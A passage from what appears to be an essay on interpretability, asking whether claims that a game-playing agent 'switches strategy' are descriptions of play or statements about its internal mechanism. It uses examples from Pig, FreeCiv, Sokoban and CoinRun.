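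None of these studies asked people to predict when an agent would change strategy. Researchers could stop recorded games at various points and ask participants whether the agent will soon begin to expand. They would tell one group that the agent switches from Tatamo's strategy to Suomi's, give another a single rule that relates expansion to the state of the game, and give a third no explanation.

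### Description or mechanism

The result of such a test would matter most to people who regard "switching" as a description of play. Zhang and colleagues defend this kind of explanation by arguing that it only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, though they accept that theirs may not match the agent's decision process. People attribute goals to other people, pets and robots without knowing their inner workings, and these rough accounts help them plan.

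The main objection is that a description can fit every recorded game and still fail in a new situation. For example, one program that plays Pig might use the three-integer rule and check the scores on every turn. Another might play the same way until someone reaches 71, then store the word "bold" in memory and play boldly for the rest of the game. Because scores in Pig never fall, the two programs play identically in every ordinary game. Both fit the description "it switches to bold play at 71", but only the second has an internal switch.

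A researcher can tell the two programs apart by restoring a late position and lowering both scores to 50. The first program becomes cautious again and the second stays bold. Someone who defends descriptions can reply that this is still a difference in behaviour, which a better description would include. The researcher needs to test more situations, but doesn't have to look inside the program.

This reply works for Pig because the situation to test is obvious. In a large game, no one can try every change, and knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose which changes are worth testing. It also lets them alter the agent deliberately, as the Sokoban and CoinRun experiments did. McGrath and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanations that reflect a network's computation and "some alternative rationalisation".

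A mechanism can be too detailed to help anyone predict play. The FreeCiv agent's mechanism is already known, and a complete list of its learned probabilities would explain every choice it makes between rules. But few people could read that list and foresee how the agent's empire would grow. An opponent might find a short description, such as "few cities at first, then many," far more useful.

The two views conflict less once the claim about a switch is specific. Good predictions in new games are enough to support the claim that the agent's play changes from one recognisable pattern to another. Showing that a shortage of land caused the change requires altering the amount of land. To show that the agent gave up one strategy and adopted another, researchers need to find something inside it that represents those strategies and controls its play. The FreeCiv agent does not support this last claim,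 because it chooses only between individual rules.
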